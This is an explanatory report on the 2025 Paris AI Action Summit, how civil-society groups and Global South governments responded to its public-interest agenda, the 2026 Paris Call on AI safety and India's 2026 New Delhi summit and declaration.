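# Civil society and Global South support for the Paris AI Action Summit's public-interest agenda

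## What did the Paris summit put on the agenda?

The Artificial Intelligence Action Summit was an international meeting on AI policy that France and India co-chaired in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. It followed summits in the United Kingdom in 2023 and South Korea in 2024, which dealt mainly with frontier risks. These are severe dangers from the most capable AI models, such as help with weapons or loss of human control. France widened the agenda to include work, the environment and poorer countries' access to AI, with public-interest AI at the centre. Public-interest AI is built or funded to serve the public instead of private profit, though people dispute what qualifies.

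Opinion on that choice split at once. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called the summit a "missed opportunity" in Anthropic's statement *Paris AI Summit* and asked for "greater focus and urgency" (Euronews, 2025). The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on extreme risks from AI, urged countries not to sign the summit's declaration, according to *France's AI Action Summit*, Laura Caroli's analysis for the Washington think tank CSIS. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the British defence institute RUSI, described a turn to "boosterism".

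Many civil society organisations (groups independent of government and business, such as charities, rights groups and unions) had a different complaint. Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit review* recalls that at the Seoul meeting the year before, some of them objected that narrow corporate interests dominated the field of AI safety, and asked for tests of how systems affect people in real situations. They cared most about present-day harms from AI, such as discrimination, surveillance, poor working conditions and pollution, and about the concentration of power, meaning control of computing, data, models and markets by a few companies or states. To them, Paris looked like an overdue widening of the subject. But most of their support was conditional, and some were as disappointed as Amodei, for nearly the opposite reason. AlgorithmWatch's *AI Action Summit in Paris* also calls the summit a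 missed opportunity, in this case to challenge the "bigger-is-better" mentality of large technology companies.

### The summits before Paris

The British government limited its November 2023 meeting at Bletchley Park to about 100 people, with 28 countries and the European Union represented. The declaration they agreed, published by the UK government as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, especially in cybersecurity and biotechnology. The governments also recognized present-day harms. They noted that AI was already used in housing, employment and justice, and listed fairness, accountability, bias mitigation, privacy and data protection as matters that needed attention. But their plan for what to do next covered only frontier risk. They would build a shared scientific understanding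 of the dangers and develop national policies to match.

The Seoul summit followed in May 2024. Ten countries and the EU signed the leaders' declaration, and 27 countries and the EU signed a ministerial statement the next day, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). Governments there spoke of including a wider range of voices, but the main practical result was an agreement to link national AI safety institutes in an international network, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024). A group of AI companies also made voluntary commitments on the safety of frontier models.

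### Five tracks

The Paris summit was far larger, with more than 1,000 participants from over 100 countries. The French government divided the preparation into five tracks, each led by its own envoy. More than 700 people from governments, companies, universities and non-governmental organisations worked on them from the summer of 2024. The French government's *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit* describes the purpose of each track.

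The track on public-interest AI started from three concerns: growing inequality between those who control AI and those who only use it, progress confined to a few private firms, and social problems such as cancer left unsolved because data were scarce and projects scattered. In response, France proposed a global platform to fund and share datasets, open models and other common resources. The future-of-work track aimed for negotiation between employers and workers over AI and better measurement of its effects on jobs. The innovation and culture track covered copyright, artists' pay, reliable news and faster adoption of AI by business.

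The organisers put safety in the fourth track, trust in AI. Its envoy, Guillaume Poupard, was to cover cybersecurity, serious malicious use, the manipulation of information and discrimination, and to take stock of the companies' earlier safety commitments. The plan still included frontier risks, but they ranked lower than they had at Bletchley, where safety had been the aim. The Paris organisers described safety as central to trust, and trust as a precondition for the "overarching aim" of public-interest AI.

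India co-chaired the working group for the last track, global governance, which also provided the strongest argument for including more countries. The French government calculated that only seven countries took part in all the major international initiatives on AI, while 119 took part in none. Most of those 119 are in what people loosely call the Global South, meaning Africa, Latin America and much of Asia.

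### The Paris Statement

The summit's joint text is the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet, or Paris Statement. The Council of the European Union's *End of written procedure* (2025) records that member states approved it as a non-binding instrument on 6 February, four days before the summit opened. A note at the top of the copy in Digital Watch's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) limits it to civil uses, excluding military AI, in line with the earlier summits.

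The signatories named six priorities.

1. On access, they promised to reduce digital divides and help developing countries build their own capacity. The means was the public-interest platform, which France launched as Current AI with $400 million in commitments.
2. On openness and trustworthiness, AI should be "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy". No measure goes with the adjectives.
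3. Market concentration gets four words, "and avoiding market concentration", inside a priority about making innovation thrive and driving industrial recovery. The French press kit had been blunter and called the concentration of the AI market excessive.
4. On work, the signatories backed a network of observatories to study the effects of AI on jobs, training and working conditions. This was one point where the two camps were close, since Amodei had also asked governments to monitor the economic effects of AI.
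5. On sustainability, they welcomed an observatory of AI's energy use, run with the International Energy Agency, and observed that no earlier summit had discussed AI and energy in this way. Before the summit the French government had said that AI's energy use was on an "untenable trajectory" and had wanted commitments on low-carbon power and new standards. The Statement has neither.
6. On international cooperation, they reaffirmed two bodies already planned at the United Nations, a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on its governance.

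The Statement has a short paragraph on safety near the end, which ties the benefits of AI to "advancing Trust and Safety". The signatories commended the Bletchley and Seoul meetings as "essential in progressing international cooperation on AI safety" and noted "the voluntary commitments launched there". Their only promise in the paragraph was to "keep addressing the risks of AI to information integrity" and to do further work on transparency. The word "safety" occurs several times in the Statement, so Caroli's judgement that the concept of AI safety seemed to have disappeared from the official documents is too strong here. The judgement is right about frontier risks, since the Statement does not mention catastrophic harm, weapons or loss of control.

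Given the summit's reputation, the joint text has surprisingly little on present-day harms. It lists human rights, gender equality and consumer protection among topics for "global reflection", but does not mention surveillance, or the bias, privacy and accountability concerns that governments had named at Bletchley. The Paris agenda was broader than those of earlier summits, adding energy, labour markets, access and market power, but its joint text had less on discrimination and data protection.

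Published counts of the signatories differ. The official copy from the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) lists 58 countries, plus the European Union and the African Union Commission. Caroli counts 61 countries and blocs. The Digital Watch list has 73 entries because it includes organisations such as UNESCO and the AI company Hugging Face; it also lists Estonia twice and omits Cambodia. The Canadian list includes seven African states, compared with three represented at Bletchley, and both China and India signed.

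The United States and the United Kingdom did not sign the declaration, for largely different reasons. A British spokesperson said it offered too little "practical clarity on global governance" and did too little to address harder questions of national security. Many safety advocates also thought the text was weak. The American government reportedly disliked the emphasis on multilateral cooperation and the references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment, which were the parts public-interest groups had wanted.

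### What the public and the experts had asked for

Before the summit, five organisations ran a public consultation in partnership with the French organisers: Make.org, a platform for online participation; The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI governance; Sciences Po, the Paris university; the AI & Society Institute at the École normale supérieure; and the French Digital Council, a government advisory body. The resulting report, *What are your ideas for shaping AI to serve the public good?* (2024), takes its title from the question they asked. Between September and early November 2024, 11,661 people took part, submitting 575 proposals and casting 121,325 votes for, against or neutral. The organisers then grouped similar proposals into 15 popular ideas and 9 that divided voters.

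The most popular idea on Make.org's results page for *What are your ideas for shaping AI to serve the public good?* was monitoring the expansion of AI and defining its role in society, with 86% agreement. Common ethics and global governance had 85%, using AI to safeguard democracies (chiefly against disinformation) had 84%, and stronger legal frameworks had 81%. The top idea included keeping AI under human control and preventing a "potential loss of control", so the public separated present-day worries from frontier ones less neatly than the professionals did. Participants were less enthusiastic about AI in government, with 43% for and 43% against a proposal to simplify all administrative procedures with AI. Axel Dauchez, the president of Make.org, said at a meeting recorded in the Conseil national du numérique's *IA : la voie citoyenne* that most participants accepted AI as an aid to human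 judgement, even in medical diagnosis, but rejected it as a substitute.

These figures come from volunteers rather than a representative sample, and people who volunteer for an online consultation on AI probably hold stronger views on it than the general public. Older people were also overrepresented. Those aged 55 and over cast 53% of the votes but make up 42% of the comparison population.

The Future Society separately consulted more than 200 experts and organisations on five continents, including academics, non-profits and unions. Their requests were more specific than the public's, and on several points they were tougher than anything governments then signed.

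| Subject | Public consultation | Expert consultation | Paris Statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules for AI companies | Stronger legal frameworks, possibly a dedicated European agency | A public report card on companies' commitments; clear thresholds for oversight | Takes note of voluntary commitments |
| Global governance | A worldwide or European ethics committee; regular scientific reports, as on climate change | Scientific cooperation on AI risks; a real role for civil society and the Global South | Support for the UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue |
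| Work | Action to prevent mass job losses and support for those who lose their jobs | An international task force on labour-market disruption | A network of observatories |
| Environment | Limits on AI's impact, with a halt if it becomes too harmful | Mandatory efficiency standards; a public ranking of models | An energy observatory and shared knowledge |
| Education | Training in ethical use and in the biases of AI | A global programme on AI and critical thinking | Training and education as topics for the work observatories |

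The organisers could fairly claim that the summit's themes were ones people had asked for, and much of the substance on global governance also matches what they wanted. But where participants wanted law, thresholds or mandatory standards, governments offered observation and discussion. The Statement contains no commitment to regulate anything.

### Investment and "red tape"

The week also promoted AI investment, which often got more press attention than the public-interest agenda. Shortly before the summit, President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of private investment in data centres and AI projects in France, more than 250 times the sum committed to Current AI. Euronews described France as "open for business". In his speech on 10 February, Macron promoted the country's nuclear electricity to investors with the line "plug, baby, plug", a play on Donald Trump's "drill, baby, drill".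 Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, presented plans for €200 billion of AI investment across the EU, three-quarters of it from a private initiative.

Leaders at the summit also called for lighter regulation. The American vice-president, JD Vance, warned that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry", and he singled out European laws on online platforms and data protection. Von der Leyen and Macron disagreed with Washington about much else, but she said "We have to cut red tape – and we will", and he indicated that the EU would simplify its rules. Sandra Wachter, who studies technology law at the Oxford Internet Institute, told Computer Weekly that she often asks people to list the laws blocking progress, and that in many areas there are none. Soon after the summit, the EU dropped its planned AI liability directive, which was meant to help people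 seek redress when AI systems infringe their rights.

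## Which civil-society groups welcomed the agenda, and on what conditions?

Most of the civil-society groups that responded to the summit liked the public-interest agenda but disliked the talk of deregulation that came with it. How favorably they judged the summit depended largely on which of the two they considered central to it.

The warmest verdict came from Mike Bracken, who is not strictly part of civil society. He is a founding partner of Public Digital, a digital transformation consultancy. He told Computer Weekly that people would look back on Paris as the moment when AI "was reset as a public asset" to help with health and education instead of extending the reach of monopolistic technology companies. He had attended many government events that ended in "statements and handshakes and warm words", and thought the ones that mattered produced institutions and money. Current AI had a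 budget and a list of funders from the start. The world already had plenty of ethics committees and think tanks, he said in Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit*, but no public institution that acted globally to create AI for public use. His condition was that governments must intervene in markets to get the outcomes they want.

Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, was nearly as pleased, mainly because of how people in Paris talked about open-source AI, which anyone may inspect, use and adapt. Mitchell Baker, chair of the Mozilla Foundation, recalled that at Bletchley open-source AI "was framed as a risk". In Paris she saw more people recognising that openness was essential to safety. Linda Griffin, Mozilla's vice-president for global affairs, agreed that the summit had changed that conversation. Mozilla has an interest here because it makes open-source software, but Griffin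 pointed out that the leading AI companies also have a commercial interest in opposing open source and have briefed policymakers against it. She did not want openness without limits ("Open for open's sake is bad"), and the anti-regulation speeches worried her. Some of her warmest praise was for the fringe events, where people could express their anger at the concentration of the market.

### Good aims, little action

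Creative Commons' *The AI Action Summit & Civil Society's (Possible) Impact* is favourable but more cautious. Creative Commons, the non-profit that publishes standard licences for sharing creative work, took part officially and spoke on a panel about governance. Its staff welcomed the diversity of civil-society voices on panels and in workshops, and heard from other groups that the tone differed markedly from that of the British and Korean summits. Their condition was that governments pay for computing, training and openly licensed datasets. Philanthropy, they wrote, "is not a business model" for something that will become public infrastructure. They found the political statements about the public interest "repeated but vague".

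Gaia Marcus, who directs the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British data and AI research body, left Paris feeling that AI was at a crossroads between serving corporate or narrow national interests and leading to cooperation between countries. She told Computer Weekly that, for a summit "framed around action", she had wanted governments to start building institutions and alternatives to the big companies' systems. She liked the idea of Current AI but said it would need many sources of funding to stay independent, and should be open about where its money went. Her colleague Andrew Strait expected its funders to exert conflicting pressures, and thought much would depend on who sat on its board.

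Access Now's *AI Action Summit* also uses the phrase "missed opportunity", this time for human rights. Access Now, an international digital-rights organisation, thought the Paris Statement "had the right intentions but was devoid of tangible action". It welcomed Current AI and asked it to fund digital-rights movements and put marginalised groups first. It found that the Paris outcome fell short of what governments had already agreed at the United Nations. According to Access Now, several General Assembly resolutions over the previous 18 months had asserted that human rights law applies throughout an AI system's life and called for a ban on systems that cannot comply with it.

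Access Now also complained that the organisers had invited few civil-society organisations to the official event, especially from the "global majority", its term for the Global South. This seems to conflict with the diversity that Creative Commons welcomed, and neither organisation gave numbers. They may have applied different standards. Creative Commons described a change from earlier summits, while Access Now thought the summit should have centred on the people AI harms and saw it centre on technology companies instead.

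### The harsher critics

Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West, who run the AI Now Institute, a research group in New York, attended the summit as delegates and issued a statement during it. They "strongly support" the French effort to build an open, decentralised ecosystem for public-interest AI, but feared it would fail unless governments were equally committed to exposing how the market is "rigged in favour of a few tech giants". A handful of firms control the infrastructure and the routes to customers, so they are best placed to capture the value of what others build. Kak and Myers West also wanted employees to have a decisive say in how employers use AI, "if at all", whereas most of the summit's solutions for work concerned retraining. They objected to the prominence of military AI on the agenda, a subject the joint declaration excluded.

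AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that investigates automated decision-making, was glad that AI's environmental costs had reached international politics and that some of the money was going to Current AI. Its directors, Angela Müller and Matthias Spielkamp, thought many of the other announcements were based on the idea that Europe needed more and bigger AI under looser rules, which they summed up as "We need to copy-paste the US." They would have preferred targeted systems for particular social problems, and thought large general-purpose models mostly benefited a few companies.

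Abeba Birhane gave the harshest judgement in *Bending the arc of AI towards the public interest*. She founded the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin and spoke on the summit's panel about public-interest AI. She wrote that Paris was "progress in the right direction" compared with Bletchley and Seoul, with more varied participants and timely subjects. But she heard hardly any discussion of market concentration, state-backed surveillance or the race for military AI, and wrote that in the larger context this silence "takes us two steps backwards". Griffin did hear much about market concentration, but at the fringe events.

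### Voices from the Global South

Nyalleng Moorosi, a former Google engineer, is a research fellow at the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which works independently of the large technology companies. She told Computer Weekly that public money for shared AI was promising, and hoped the turn to open source would favour small models built for a particular place and need. "Africans have to think about cost," she said, adding that a shortage of money and computing forces developers to be creative. She prefers small models for critical uses because people can more easily audit them and catch their errors. She also wanted laws to stop technology companies paying people less for the same work because of where they live, a subject the Paris Statement does not cover.

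Maricarmen Sequera, director of the Paraguayan digital-rights group TEDIC, thought the summit one of the most relevant events she had attended. But in *AI Action Summit*, TEDIC judged the declaration weak and Latin America "largely absent", in contrast to the African Union's notable presence. TEDIC counted 12 Latin American and Caribbean signatories, so its complaint is about influence. Chile, Brazil and Costa Rica attended but barely affected the agenda, and the few panels on social and ethical questions were low-profile and dominated by technology corporations. The French organisers had held consultations on the summit's themes in 2024, but TEDIC reported criticism that the drafters had not consulted civil society or academics on the declaration's text. TEDIC warned that without a common strategy, the region could be left behind or become a testing ground for AI.

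### Does open, publicly funded AI weaken concentrated power?

Much of the enthusiasm for Current AI comes from concern about the power of a few companies. They control the leading models and the data and tools behind them, so everyone else has to rent access on their terms. Marcus worried about governments "paying extortionate rents to a few technology companies for a generation". If governments and foundations pay for models, datasets and tools and release them openly, universities, small firms and poorer countries can build on them without anyone's permission, and outsiders can audit them more easily. Griffin told Computer Weekly that people in Europe had realised that countries other than the United States and China cannot compete at all without open systems, a view voiced by Current AI's head, Martin Tisné.

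Strait was sympathetic but saw a gap in the argument. Large companies are also entitled to use open projects, and in the past they have treated open-source communities as a source of free labour for their own closed products. He thought openness could put other organisations on a more equal footing when it gives them "access to something private companies already have". But if a public body releases something the companies lack, the companies may well profit most from it. Birhane gives the example of a large, representative health dataset, which can greatly benefit profit-first companies without benefiting the public at all.

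Moorosi worried that public AI might still run on cloud computing rented from private companies, and that the contracts might leave it unclear who owns the public's data or what can be shared. If a health ministry trains an open model on rented servers, for example, anyone may copy the model, but the ministry still has to pay the cloud company to run it and may find it hard to move its patients' data elsewhere.

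Openness therefore weakens the companies' control over models much more than their control over computing. It could bring the cloud providers more business, since everyone who adopts an open model needs somewhere to run it. Smaller models ease the problem because they need less computing. Governments can also use their buying power, and Griffin suggested writing open-source requirements into public procurement. None of this removes the market distortions that Kak and Myers West wanted governments to highlight, and Strait himself said open source would not solve everything.

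The supply of open material is also less secure than assumed. Creative Commons reported that some creators and organisations were choosing more restrictive licences, or hesitating to share at all, to regain control over how their work is used as training data.

### What counts as the public interest?

Speakers in Paris used the phrase "public interest AI" so often that the podcast Computer Says Maybe recorded a live show just after the summit about what they might have meant by it. The guests included Birhane, Kak, and Astha Kapoor of the Aapti Institute, a research firm in Bangalore.

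Moorosi wanted a proper definition, to prevent companies from capturing the term. Marcus thought public-interest AI should go on meaning "loads of different things", provided this did not lead to "public interest washing", where the label makes ordinary commercial projects look respectable. Birhane went further and argued that most of the existing meanings were mistaken. She described three, which overlap:

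1. **Public institutions build their own AI.** Governments or funders give universities and civil-society organisations the resources to do so, for example to train large language models for European languages. Birhane objects that this often copies what industry already does.
2. **"AI for good".** People apply AI to social problems, such as the UN's Sustainable Development Goals. In her view many of these problems need political will and structural change, and adding AI gives only an illusion of progress.
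3. **Better versions of existing systems.** Developers make models less biased or more representative, often by collecting better data. But a more accurate model can also be a more effective tool of surveillance.

According to Birhane, they all give the public more AI, or the companies better data, while power stays where it was. Her alternatives would help people to check AI, bargain over it and refuse it. She asks for independent audits, with results in repositories that regulators and others can use. She also wants public databases on governments' AI purchases, data centres' energy and water use, military contracts and lobbying. Her alternatives also include unions, such as those of African data workers, and legal action like that brought by the British non-profit Foxglove.

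Birhane's argument is persuasive about biased systems, where a technical improvement can make a harmful use worse, but it is less convincing as a general rule. She writes that such technical solutions "are never developed outside of corporate silos", yet her own good examples include Māori language technologies. These differ from a European language model more in who controls them and whether the people concerned wanted them than in how much AI they involve. She also concedes that it might be wrong to call all the projects she criticises unhelpful.

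Still, the public consultation before the summit gives her view some support, since participants were much keener on monitoring AI than on using it in government. Current AI's launch plans drew on both ideas of the public interest. Computer Weekly listed AI auditing and measuring social and environmental impact alongside new datasets and open-source tools.

### Did the wider agenda push out frontier risks?

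Many safety advocates thought the debate was about the wrong subject. Caroli's analysis for CSIS describes "extreme disappointment" among organisations that had been enthusiastic after Bletchley. Frontier models had become far more capable since then, but discussion of losing control of them had moved to side events. Many of the companies that made safety commitments in Seoul had complied with them, yet none presented its safety framework in Paris, where they talked about innovation and showed new products.

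Groups that welcomed the agenda usually argued that earlier summits had neglected people whom AI was already harming. The Center for the Study of Organized Hate's *AI Impact Summit 2026* cites critics who said a "speculative existential risk narrative" had drawn attention away from regulating real harms to privacy and fairness. The centre, a non-profit that studies hate and extremism, calls the Paris vision "a welcome step" but says it lacked real measures for accountability.

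This fairly describes Bletchley, where governments made plans only for frontier risks, but it does not show that frontier risks deserved less attention in 2025. The rights groups did not gain the attention that safety advocates lost, since the Paris Statement has little on the rights groups' concerns either. The leaders spent much of their time on investment and competition, which neither group had asked for.

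Several of the groups that welcomed the wider agenda also wanted binding safety rules. Marcus called for incentives to make general-purpose models safe, because so much else is built on them, and for shared standards like those for aviation and medicines. She thought like-minded countries should continue the work on safety in other forums. Strait told Computer Weekly that the public and businesses need reassurance that AI is safe, and "you can't do that without regulation". TEDIC complained that safety "took a backseat" in Paris. Bracken, by contrast, thought preoccupation with existential risk was as untenable as the market's exuberance.

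By 2026 some campaigners from the two camps were working together. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), published in March, calls for keeping humans in charge of AI. Its supporters include the American Federation of Teachers and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, alongside Pause AI and the Future of Life Institute, which had urged countries not to sign the Paris Statement.

### The Paris Call of November 2026

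France itself returned to frontier risks 21 months after the summit. On 9 November 2026, Macron hosted a meeting of political leaders, AI executives and researchers, many of them on video, which produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Call, published in full in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), covers the dangers that the 2025 Statement left out, including cyberattacks, chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and loss of control.

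The signatories promise a common framework for testing frontier models and managing their risks, and a public repository for non-sensitive findings. Developers commit to disclosing their models' capabilities and known risks, and to building in ways to shut the models down, even during training and internal use. They also agree to support independent evaluation, but only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". Governments and companies are to share warnings of serious incidents, and governments promise whistleblowers confidential channels. Developers acknowledge that people can remove the safeguards from open models, and say they want to address this while preserving the benefits of openness.

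The text has no deadlines or penalties. Stanciuc (2026) noted in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* that it sets no shared limits on risk, and reported that the French safety group CeSIA thought it was too weak.

The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six signatory countries: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The list that Government.nl published the next day adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The United Kingdom had refused to sign the 2025 Statement. The companies that signed include OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. The United States did not sign, although its Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions. According to Stanciuc, China, Google and Meta did not sign either. India, France's co-chair in 2025, is on neither list.

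Four civil-society organisations signed at first: LawZero, SaferAI and AI Safety Connect, which all work on AI safety, and Ifri, a French institute of international relations. None of the groups that had conditionally welcomed the public-interest agenda was among them. The text does not mention discrimination, working conditions, energy use or market concentration.

Some of its methods are nonetheless close to those Birhane proposed, such as independent testing, published results and incident reporting. The main difference is the harms they are meant to catch. Governments that signed the Call recognise a need for clear legal responsibility in cases of "large-scale damages", which would not help someone who loses a job or a benefit to a biased system.

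## What did India want from co-chairing, and what did it do as the next host?

At the Paris summit in February 2025, the Indian government wanted poorer countries to have the means to build and use AI, a different priority from those of the safety advocates and the rights groups. In his opening address as co-chair, Prime Minister Narendra Modi argued that governance is "not just about managing risks and rivalries" but also about promoting innovation for the global good and ensuring "access to all, especially in the Global South".

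Modi said the Global South was short of computing power, talent, data and money. These shortages worsen one another. A country that trains good engineers but has no computers for them to work on will probably lose the engineers, and then has to buy foreign systems built with foreign data.

To illustrate the data problem, Modi said that an AI app can explain a medical report in plain language, but if asked for a picture of someone writing with their left hand, it will most likely show the right, because right-handed writers dominate the training data. Such imbalances do more harm when they affect a language or a disease. Modi proposed that countries pool resources, develop open-source systems, build good datasets "free from biases" and root the technology in local conditions. Broader datasets would reduce bias, though no dataset is entirely free of it.

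He was less worried about jobs than most unions were. He said technology changes the nature of work but does not make it disappear, so people need new skills. He also wanted AI models to be smaller and use fewer resources, and pointed out that the human brain runs on less power than most lightbulbs.

India could offer its own model of digital public infrastructure, meaning shared, state-backed digital systems for identity, payments and data exchange on which companies and public bodies can build services. Modi said India had built this infrastructure for more than 1.4 billion people at very low cost. In a report from the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI, 2024), the Indian minister Jitin Prasada had already written that other nations wanted to copy it and that he expected India's AI products to follow the same path.

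Modi spent two sentences near the end of his speech on fears of superhuman machines. He said some people worry about them, but only humans hold the key to "our collective future and shared destiny". That assumes the point in dispute, since those who worry doubt that humans would keep control.

In his closing address, the Prime Minister of India promised full support for an "AI Foundation" and a "Council for Sustainable AI", which appear to be Current AI and the Coalition for Sustainable AI. He asked for the Global Partnership on AI to be "truly global" and to take more account of the Global South's needs. He also offered to host the next summit, and the Embassy of India in Paris (2025) announced the same day that India would do so.

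### Other governments in Paris

India's priorities partly overlapped with those of African governments. Amani Abou-Zeid, then the African Union's commissioner for infrastructure and energy, also asked for computing power and skilled people. According to the African Union's *Africa at the Forefront of AI Revolution* (2025), she wanted legal frameworks as well, to protect citizens' "rights and freedoms", because carelessly designed systems can perpetuate inequality. Modi spoke about bias and privacy but did not mention rights. Abou-Zeid called preserving African languages and cultures a crucial ethical issue.

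The African Union was perhaps too hopeful about AI's economic benefits. It put the possible gain by 2030 as high as $1.5 trillion, and equated that sum with 6% of African GDP. These figures cannot both be right, since $1.5 trillion is roughly half of Africa's current annual output.

Ministers from Ghana, Nigeria, Rwanda and Togo discussed more basic needs, and the shortage of data centres came up repeatedly, according to the consultancy Dalberg (2025). Africa has about 1% of the world's data-centre capacity, and only 37% of its people are online, compared with 67% worldwide. African AI start-ups received $220 million in 2023, about 0.25% of global investment in AI.

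### The New Delhi summit

India opened the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi on 16 February 2026, the first in the series to take place in the Global South. It had three themes, or "sutras" (People, Planet and Progress), and seven tracks, or "chakras". For the first time, people could attend without an invitation. The government counted about 600,000 in-person attendees (Digital India, *India AI Impact Summit 2026 Witnessed Extensive Participation of Public*, 2026), compared with just over 1,000 in Paris. Computing's *On the ground at India's AI Impact Summit* describes busloads of women arriving from rural villages in the first days. Much of the event resembled a trade fair, so the attendance figure is a better measure of public interest than of how many people influenced the outcome.

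Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's electronics minister, expected more than $200 billion of investment in AI and advanced technology in India within two years, according to Nolan's *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) in Fortune. Outlook Business' *AI Impact Summit 2026 Concludes with 88 Nations & Organisations* (2026) gives a higher total of over $250 billion for infrastructure and $20 billion for advanced technology. Two Indian conglomerates made the biggest pledges. Reliance and its telecoms arm promised $110 billion over seven years, and Adani promised $100 billion by 2035. If both spend evenly, only about $50 billion of that will arrive in the first two years, so Vaishnaw's forecast depends heavily on other investors or on early spending.

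AI companies made two voluntary promises, called the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. They would publish anonymised data on how people use their systems, to help governments study the effects on jobs and productivity, and would improve testing in languages and cultures that developers have neglected. Both respond to issues Modi had raised in Paris. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who has long warned about the risks of advanced AI, thought it a good sign that there were any commitments at all. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute said people had discussed child safety, national security and loss of control "in the corridors with greater urgency than ever", but none of these topics reached the official outcome.

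### The New Delhi Declaration

The governments' joint text has seven pillars, each with at least one initiative. The Embassy of India in Belgrade reproduces the full text in *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026).

| Pillar | Main initiative |
|---|---|
| Democratising AI resources | A charter on wider access to basic AI resources |
| Economic growth and social good | A collection of successful AI uses for other countries to copy |
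| Secure and trusted AI | A shared store of tools, benchmarks and good practice |
| Science | A network of research institutions that use AI |
| Access for social empowerment | A platform for exchanging lessons on adoption |
| Human capital | Principles for retraining and a guide to workforce development |
| Resilience, innovation and efficiency | Principles for efficient AI and a guide to infrastructure |

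The word "voluntary" occurs ten times in the Declaration. The governments only "take note of" most of the initiatives, which commits them to nothing. Nolan credits the Declaration with ambitions on ethical safeguards and transparency, but neither term is in the text. The words "safety", "risk" and "rights" are also missing, although the Paris Statement mentioned safety and human rights.

More governments endorsed the New Delhi Declaration than had signed in Paris, and others joined after the announcement. It had 88 endorsers on 21 February, including international organisations. By 24 February Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala had brought the total to 91, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). The embassy's copy lists 89, including Bangladesh but not the other two. Twelve African states are on that list, up from seven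 in Paris. Rwanda is the only one of the four states whose ministers Dalberg mentions that appears there.

The United States and the United Kingdom, which had refused to sign in Paris, both endorsed the New Delhi text, as did China. The wording probably made it easier for the United States to endorse. The text does not mention inclusivity, diversity or the environment, which had reportedly put Washington off in Paris. It treats energy as a question of efficiency and refers to "respecting national sovereignty". Britain's decision is harder to explain by the wording, since Britain had complained that the Paris text had too little on global governance and national security, and the New Delhi text has even less.

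India therefore got wider agreement than France, but on a thinner text.

### Who had a say?

Several close observers of the summit thought India had changed the discussion. Alanoca and Okolo (2026), in *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?* for the Brookings Institution, saw a less Western agenda built around "middle powers", countries seeking their own path between the United States and China. Hickok, Mohan and colleagues (2026), in *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits*, credit the government with setting up working groups and including civil-society sessions in the main programme. They write for a Delhi research centre and the Global Network Initiative, a human-rights coalition that includes technology companies. They also report that the Declaration's attention to sovereignty, access and local innovation was widely welcomed.

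But they also found that all this participation had little connection with decisions. The organisers did not allow civil society to attend on the day Modi addressed heads of state and company executives. The draft in the Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), which member states received on 10 February, is almost word for word the final text, so attendees had little left to influence when the summit opened six days later. Settling the text beforehand is normal in diplomacy, and happened in Paris too, but it makes open attendance a weak test of inclusion.

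The Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian digital-rights group, tried to measure who controlled the programme. Its founding director, Gupta (2026), reported in *India’s ‘AI Impact Summit’ Promises Little More Than Spectacle* that government bodies were involved in organising about 40% of the 793 public events and that multinationals and industry associations had another 35%, leaving about 200 for everyone else. He also searched the agenda and found "innovation" and "growth" throughout, while "surveillance", "discrimination" and "caste" were mostly absent from the titles of the high-level sessions.

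Gupta calls the search "rough". A title is a poor guide to what speakers say, and he published the day before the summit opened, so he could not have heard them. The organiser count is better evidence, although a group can be involved in a session without controlling it. His observation that company chiefs had their own roundtable, while unions and rights groups had no equivalent, does not depend on the counting.

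Alanoca and Okolo report further complaints from Alondra Nelson, a former White House science adviser. She objected that the dates clashed with the Lunar New Year and the start of Ramadan, and that the organisers gave the only all-women panel the last slot on the last day, in a distant room.

Amnesty International was more concerned with what the Indian state does with AI. *AI Impact Summit failed to rein in destructive practices of governments* cites Amnesty's own research on facial recognition in Hyderabad and on an automated welfare system in Telangana that excluded thousands of people from support with food, income and housing. This complicates Modi's argument, because a government there had access to the technology and some of its poorest citizens still lost support. Amnesty called the summits "largely irrelevant and ineffective" at producing binding protections. That is right so far,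 since none of the four declarations is binding.

Sinha (2026), who runs the campaign network European Digital Rights, objected to India's idea of democratisation itself in *India’s AI Summit Could Prove to be New Delhi's Lost Opportunity*. Sinha thought the government had reduced democratisation to more data and infrastructure for domestic companies, under very light rules. In Sinha's view, India courted American investment when it could have brought middle powers together to pool resources and share markets.

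Nearly everyone in New Delhi could support "sovereignty" because they meant different things by it. Arthur Mensch, head of the French AI company Mistral, said governments and hospitals needed control of the "turn-on and turn-off button". Michael Kratsios, the White House's technology adviser, said real sovereignty meant "owning and using best-in-class technology", by which he meant American technology. He also rejected centralised global oversight. On the sidelines of the summit, India joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on semiconductor supply chains. This decision supports Sinha's reading, though a country without its own supply of advanced chips has few alternatives.

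### India's payment system as a test

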